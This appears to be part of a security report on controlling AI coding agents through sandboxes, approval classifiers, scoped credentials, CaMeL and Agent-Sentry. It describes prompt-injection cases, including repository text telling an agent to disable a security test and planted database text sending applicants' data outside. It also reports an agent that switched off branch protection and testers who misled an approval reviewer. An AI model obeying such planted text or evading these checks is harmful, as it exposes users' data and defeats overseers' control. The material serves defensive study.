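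The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its task. But it can't catch harm inside the sandbox, such as an agent deleting unsaved work, and OpenAI's testers sometimes misled it into approving a command. Trębacz and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee security. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Default settings in the main coding agents

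Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on those plans. By 24 November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, from version 2.1.283 onward. Organisations can still choose another mode, and automated runs with no user present start in manual mode.

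The suppliers' documentation describes these defaults:

| Agent | Date of documentation | Sandbox for shell commands | Network inside the sandbox | Who decides on other commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14 May 2026 for the sandbox, 24 November for approvals | Off unless the user turns it on | Approved domains only | The classifier, or the user after repeated blocks |
| Codex | 7 June 2026 | On, with changes limited to the workspace and temporary folders | Off | The user, unless someone has selected Auto-review |
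| Cursor | 26 June and 26 August 2026 | On where the command supports it, with changes limited mainly to the workspace | Off until the user's settings open it | In Auto-review mode, a classifier that may ask the user |

An archived copy of Cursor's documentation from Tech Dev Notes (2026) shows that Auto-review mode first runs any command on the user's list of allowed commands, then tries to run other commands in the sandbox, and sends the rest to the classifier. According to Cursor's documentation from May, commands on the list skip the sandbox. A developer who adds a command to avoid a prompt may therefore remove the limits on what that command can reach.

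Copilot and Gemini CLI both left the sandbox off in Zhong and colleagues' comparison, which used documentation from March and April.

These differences matter when a check fails. Suppose an agent runs a test script that secretly contacts an unknown server. With Codex's defaults, the script can't connect to the network unless someone approves running it with more access. With Claude Code's defaults, the classifier may approve the script, which can then reach everything the developer's account can. A company can get both kinds of protection by turning on the sandbox as well as auto mode.

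OpenAI configures Codex roughly this way for its own employees. According to *Running Codex safely*, their sessions must stay in the sandbox with Auto-review on. Sessions can reach expected network destinations, are blocked from unwanted ones, and need approval for unfamiliar domains. Employees can't select full access, the mode in which Codex had deleted users' files.

### How YoloFS holds changes back

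Sandboxes and approval prompts both require a decision before a command runs, when nobody may know what it will do. YoloFS, the experimental filesystem from Zhong and colleagues, postpones most of these decisions until the effects are visible. If an agent builds a program that includes a malicious library, it works like this:

1. The agent runs `cargo build`. YoloFS sits between the command and the disk, and handles every file operation by the command and the programs it starts.
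2. The build creates, changes and deletes files. YoloFS stores these changes separately and leaves the originals alone. The agent sees the changed files, as if the changes were real.
3. The library's script tries to read the developer's private key. YoloFS pauses the script and asks the developer about that file. The developer can answer once or set a rule for the future, and if nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses.
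4. When the command finishes, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed and which requests it refused.
5. If the result looks wrong, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try a different library. YoloFS keeps the abandoned version too, in case going back was the mistake.
6. At the end of the session, the developer reviews the remaining changes and either applies them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't make this decision or alter the access rules.

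The question in step 3 names a file, so the developer doesn't have to work out what a command might do. The rule also applies however a program tries to open the file, so it covers shell commands as well as file tools.

Claude Code with YoloFS corrected the damage itself in eight of the 11 test projects with hidden damage. In one, the agent treated a linter's deletion of two files as unusual and went back to the earlier snapshot.

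In the other three cases, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent considered normal. An installer replaced the project's settings and keys with standard values, which the agent judged safe. The original files survived in all 11 cases because YoloFS had not yet applied the changes, but in these three only the user's final review could stop them from being applied.

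The researchers also gave five setups 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying, deleting or searching for files:

| Setup | Tasks completed correctly | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's interruptions from about 100 to about 45 across all the tasks, without reducing its success rate. Codex interrupted just as rarely, because its sandbox already lets it change project files freely. Unlike Codex, YoloFS lets users undo those changes and see which file a request concerns.

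The test used a version of Claude Code from before auto mode became the default, so the reduction in prompts would probably be smaller today. A program answered every request with "allow", so the results show how often YoloFS requests approval, but not whether people would answer well.

Developers could also come to approve the final review out of habit. In a speed test that built the Linux kernel, YoloFS applied changes to more than 100,000 files at the end. Applying them added only 3.5 seconds, but nobody could have read the list. To save time, a developer might check only deletions and changes outside the project, but could then miss that the agent had replaced a file of real data with invented data.

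YoloFS is open source but runs only on Linux. The researchers have connected it to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini. Companies that want something similar now can run an agent on a disposable copy of a project and review the differences before merging them. This protects the original files but doesn't show the agent what each command did.

### What reversal cannot undo

Restoring files doesn't undo anything that happened outside the filesystem.

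| What the agent did | After the user discards its file changes |
|---|---|
| Deleted the project's source code | The code is intact |
| Read a database password into its prompt | The model provider may still have a copy |
| Emailed a customer | The customer still has the email |
| Paid an invoice | The supplier still has the money |
| Changed the structure of a live database | The database stays changed, and the restored code may no longer work with it |

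YoloFS asks the user before a command reads the password. But by default it doesn't ask about files inside the project, where developers often keep keys, so someone has to set a rule for those files in advance. It also doesn't restrict the network, so a command could send a project's keys to a stranger and leave no changed files for the user to review. YoloFS therefore needs a separate network limit.

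OpenAI's guide for security executives suggests identifying the most consequential action an agent can complete before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For an agent that can only edit staged files, that might be a bad code draft. If the agent can also use the payment system, it might be a payment to the wrong supplier. The company can ask for a refund, but the supplier has to agree to it.

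## Narrow credentials and checks at the affected system

A company may not be able to recover a wrong payment, so it has good reason to stop one before the payment system accepts it. It can give the agent a credential that covers one task instead of a whole account, and have the system that carries out the action check the details of each request. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. A payment system would then enforce its own spending limits, whatever the agent requested or its harness allowed.

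### One request from start to end

In an example from OpenAI's guide, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, a program that turns text into structured data. The steps below combine the guide's account of credentials with the architecture that Oswal and Cadeddu describe.

1. The company's identity system registers the task by creating a token. The token records who asked, which agent will do the work and what the task allows: reading one repository, running approved tests and opening a draft pull request, which proposes a change for others to review.
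2. The agent's runtime proves its identity. A helper program beside the agent, called a sidecar, obtains a credential that proves which program is making the request.
3. A credential broker exchanges the task token for a short-lived credential that works only for this repository and these actions.
4. When the agent tries to open the pull request, a policy check compares the action and its parameters, such as the repository and branch, with the company's rules. It also consults a kill switch, so an operator can stop the agent at its next action without waiting for a credential to expire.
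5. The system logs the decision and the result, along with the developer, the agent and the task.
6. When the task ends, its credentials expire and someone reviews any lasting changes.

If the bug turns out to be in another repository, the agent has to pause and request a new grant. Requesting access as needed avoids having to guess every permission in advance, but it brings back some of the interruptions that lead people to grant too much access.

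Where the check happens also matters. In Oswal and Cadeddu's example of a support agent sending an email, the check returns its decision to the agent, which then sends the email or doesn't. An agent that also had an ordinary mail password could skip the check. The mail system must therefore reject unchecked requests, or the company must ensure the agent has no other way to send mail.

Even a complete set of checks can approve a compromised agent. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that every step would run the same way if someone had replaced one of the agent's software libraries the day before.

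### Keeping the secret away from the model

The model doesn't need to see the credential in step 3, because the harness or a broker can attach it after the model has composed the request. If the secret never enters the prompt, it can't reach the model provider through the prompt, and the model can't repeat it in an email. In SUDP, a stricter research design by Zhou and Zhang, the user approves a standardised description of one operation, and a custodian that holds the secret carries out only that operation.

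Keeping a credential in a broker protects the secret better than the access. An agent that can't read the mail password but can ask the broker to send mail can still misuse that access for as long as it lasts. Like Hardy's compiler, the broker then uses its own authority on behalf of another party, in this case an agent that an outsider may have influenced.

The credential therefore has to include the task's limits, but some of them may be missing from it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The company's policy records both the content and the recipient, but the credential specifies only "send mail". The mail service accepts the credential and would deliver any message to Bob. If E is the set of effects that the credential and checks allow, and P is the set the policy permits, a safe design requires E ⊆ P. In this example, E includes an email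 to Bob that P excludes, even though each component worked correctly.

Even a precise credential may not reflect what has already happened. Suppose a task allows one purchase, and the agent gives the task to two helper agents, each with a credential for one purchase. Both stay within their limits, but the company gets two items. A retry after a timeout can also cause a duplicate purchase if the original order went through. Reserving the purchase in a shared record beforehand solves the first problem, and using the same order number for retries lets the shop recognise a duplicate. But Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the order or using a different tool, so the new attempt no longer matches the old one.

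### The parser bug

In OpenAI's example, a coding agent encounters an instruction in the repository to install an unapproved library and disable a security test. The design accounts for the possibility that the agent will follow it.

| What the agent attempts | What limits it | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the library | The dependency policy refuses it | The agent wastes time looking for another way |
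| Disabling the security test | The repository's rules block the change | The agent includes it in a proposal |
| Sending code to an unknown server | Network limits block the connection | Code leaves through an approved site |
| Merging its own change | The task's credential doesn't cover merging | A reviewer merges a harmful change |

The agent that switched off branch protection in Pluto's case had permission to change the rules meant to restrain it. The parser agent can neither merge nor change those rules, so by itself it can only propose a bad change to production.

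That protection depends on the reviewer, who may approve proposals out of habit, as users do with permission prompts. It also fails if the proposal runs before review. If a build server automatically tests every draft and holds deployment keys, harmful code could use those keys before anyone reads it. The approved tests run code that the agent has just written, so they still need a sandbox. The company also gives up some speed. The OpenAI engineer who praised OpenClaw for tracing, fixing and merging a change would have to do the merge by hand.

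### Planning before reading

Narrow credentials reduce what a manipulated agent can do, but outside text can still influence which of the permitted actions it takes. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 to prevent this by making the agent write its plan before it reads anything an outsider could have written. CaMeL is the closest thing agents have to the parameterised queries that protect databases.

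CaMeL uses two models. The planner sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. The reader, which has no tools, processes untrusted text and returns values such as a summary or an address. An interpreter inserts these values into the program as it runs. Text on a web page can change a value or determine which of the planned branches runs, but it can't add a step.

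An attacker can still do harm by changing a value, such as the account number in a payment the user requested. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL therefore tags each value with its sources and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these tags against policies at every tool call. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the reader extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The policy accepts the address but requires the subject and body of the new email to come from trusted sources.

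Such tags could have stopped the email that told Harlow about the hospital group's merger. Any text derived from the hospital group's case would carry that case's restrictions, so an email containing it would fail the check if addressed to another customer. But the reader would have used all 12 cases to write the reply, so their restrictions would apply to the entire reply, including the harmless advice about exports. The company would have to block every such reply or let someone approve exceptions. Omar, who hadn't read the other cases, would be poorly placed to do that.

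### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

In 2025, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, while keeping the agent useful. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that the tasks had made this easier, because only six of the 97 required the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks that all require replanning, and combined them with attacks to make 560 test cases.

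CaMeL let no attacks through, but it also completed no tasks, so an agent that did nothing would have had the same results. Without any defence, three of the four main models tested completed 52% to 60% of the tasks.

Newer models perform better under CaMeL's restrictions, at least on tasks that suit it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of agents and finds that protecting each one separately leaves a security gap. In its example, a coordinating agent gets job applicants' details from a database agent and asks a notification agent to send a summary to Julie. Someone has planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The coordinator pastes the summary, including the planted text, into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planner treats the message as a trusted request and adds the email to its plan.

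Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Tests of it used five models, with 949 attack cases for each, and 112 multi-step professional tasks to measure its effect on usefulness.

| Protection | Average attack success | Change in task success, all five models | Change in task success, two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | – | – |
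| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | −21.6 points | −13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | −24.8 points | −14.3 points |

Without CaMeL, only 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and 0% against GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. On these figures, a company that added CaMeL to these models would lose about 14 points of task success for a small gain in security. The better argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in a large test. However, the researchers ran CaMeL without data policies, so their results don't show how well it would protect an account number.

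Agents that operate a screen are harder to fit into this design, because each click depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes branches in advance for whatever the agent might encounter. The average plan ran to 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks. An attacker could still display a fake cookie notice to make the agent follow a branch already in the plan.

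The parser agent would have a similar problem because it can't decide which lines to change until it has read the code. CaMeL seems best suited to tasks whose steps someone could list beforehand, and an agent is least necessary for those tasks.

### Checking where each detail came from

Agent-Sentry, the system by Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues that learns from an agent's past runs, lets the agent plan as it goes. For each detail in a proposed action, it records whether the detail came from the user's request, a trusted source such as the contact list, or text that outsiders can write. It then applies up to three checks:

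1. A classifier compares the action's place in the sequence and the origins of its details with earlier runs. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as unclear.
2. For unclear actions, Agent-Sentry looks up sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, in a list from past legitimate runs, and checks that they came from a trusted source this time.
3. If that doesn't settle the matter, a language model compares the action with the user's request.

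In one set of test tasks, some users ask the agent to email a colleague, Lily. In another task, the user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, but planted text contains an instruction to email Lily. A fixed list of approved recipients would have to include Lily for the legitimate emails to go through, which would also allow the attack. Agent-Sentry detects that the address in the attack came from untrusted text, and its language model detects that the user's request did not mention sending an email.

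Sequeira and colleagues compared Agent-Sentry with CaMeL and with Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules. The tests used tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

| System | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 31.0% | 99.3% | 26.6 seconds |
| Progent | 93.7% | 88.4% | 4.3 seconds |
| Agent-Sentry with rules, on runs used to build it | 95.1% | 94.3% | 5.5 seconds |
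| Agent-Sentry with rules, on new runs | 87.1% | 93.2% | 5.5 seconds |
| Agent-Sentry with a trained classifier, on new runs | 69.1% | 91.2% | 4.3 seconds |

The researchers got Agent-Sentry's headline result, in the third row, by testing it on the same runs they had used to build its rules. They consider the comparison fair because the rival systems' policies also cover the whole test environment. But a company's agent will receive requests that nobody has recorded, so the last two rows are a better guide.

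The trained classifier did much better on the researchers' larger collection of 5,380 runs, where it allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. When they trained it only on that collection and tested it on the public tasks, it allowed just 64.4% of legitimate runs. One reason is that the public tasks often tell the agent to take every sensitive detail from a file, as in "pay the bill", which resembles an attack if the classifier considers only where the details came from. People give such instructions, so a company could see the same drop.

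Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's own model to report where each detail came from. It checks some of these reports against the original text, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the reliance without removing it. Agent-Sentry may also miss a convincing fake invoice that contains the attacker's account number, because the user did ask the agent to pay an invoice and the number is where it should be.

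### Delays, outages and unwritten rules

Oswal and Cadeddu are unusually open about the drawbacks of their architecture. Each action has to wait for a network request, a policy decision and a durable write to storage. If that took a tenth of a second, a session with 300 tool calls would take 30 seconds longer. Signing each log record before the action proceeds makes requests queue behind one another. Signing it afterwards is faster, but leaves a short period in which someone could alter the record undetected.

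If the policy check is unavailable, the architecture refuses every action, so an outage in one service stops all the agents that depend on it. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If every action needs an identity service, a broker and a policy check, and these three services fail independently at that rate, agents would be stopped for just over two hours a month. Allowing actions during an outage would keep agents running, but an attacker could then remove the protection by causing an outage.

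Each agent also needs its own sidecar, which Oswal and Cadeddu call the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. Their first governed agent required several times as much code as an ungoverned one, although later agents can reuse most of it. Detailed rules also need detailed information. For example, a check on an email's content has to receive the email, which creates another place from which private data could leak.

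The work of writing rules is the hardest burden to predict. The architecture refuses any undefined action and records its name so that an operator can define it. It keeps one entry for each type of action, because an agent tends to retry after a refusal and could otherwise fill the log. The log shows a company what its rules are missing, but the agent can't continue until someone decides what to allow. An operator with a long list of refused actions may be tempted to define them broadly.

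Progent's results suggest that written rules quickly become inadequate as tasks get longer and more varied. Progent allowed only 69.2% of legitimate runs on the larger and more varied collection that Sequeira and colleagues built, down from 93.7% on the public tasks. Li and colleagues measured completed tasks instead, and found that agents using Progent finished between 3% and 25% of the AgentDyn tasks. Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions when there were many tools, and its errors built up over long tasks until it blocked almost everything useful.

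### Can a policy express a purpose?

OpenAI says a task token can reflect the task's permitted purpose. But a payment system can't do much with a token labeled "process invoices" unless someone has translated that purpose into conditions the system can check. For example, the company could allow payments only against an approved purchase order. That rule would stop the invoice agent from renewing the document-signing subscription, and the payment system wouldn't need any information about the agent's reason for paying.

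Such translations work only when a wrong purpose usually produces an action that the system can distinguish from the right one. The examples below assume that the company has written its rules carefully.

| Task | Effects the policy permits | An action that obeys the policy but defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Say on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done | One comment on issue 745 | A comment that says the work has been cancelled |
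| Remind customers about expiring contracts | One email to each customer on a list | A reminder that offers an unapproved discount |
| Fix the parser bug | Changes to one branch and a draft pull request | A change that hides the error and leaves the bug |

More rules could catch some of these cases, such as a ban on discounts in reminder emails, but somebody has to think of each rule. Christodorescu and colleagues, who give the GitLab example, want policy languages precise enough for software to analyse how each new rule changes an agent's overall privileges. That would help a company check what its rules permit, but not whether they match what the user meant, which Zhou and Zhang treat as a separate problem from enforcing the rules.

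An agent can also be allowed to do too much because it chose a poor plan. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to prepare the same report: processing approved records locally, or sending a larger set to an outside service. The second plan may need every permission it includes, so a check for excess permissions would find none, even though the task never required the outside service.

A language model can judge purpose more flexibly, as Agent-Sentry's third check does, but it will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI recommends using language models to flag doubtful cases, but never as the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. In the parser example, enforced rules keep the agent out of production, and a person decides whether the proposed change fixes the bug.
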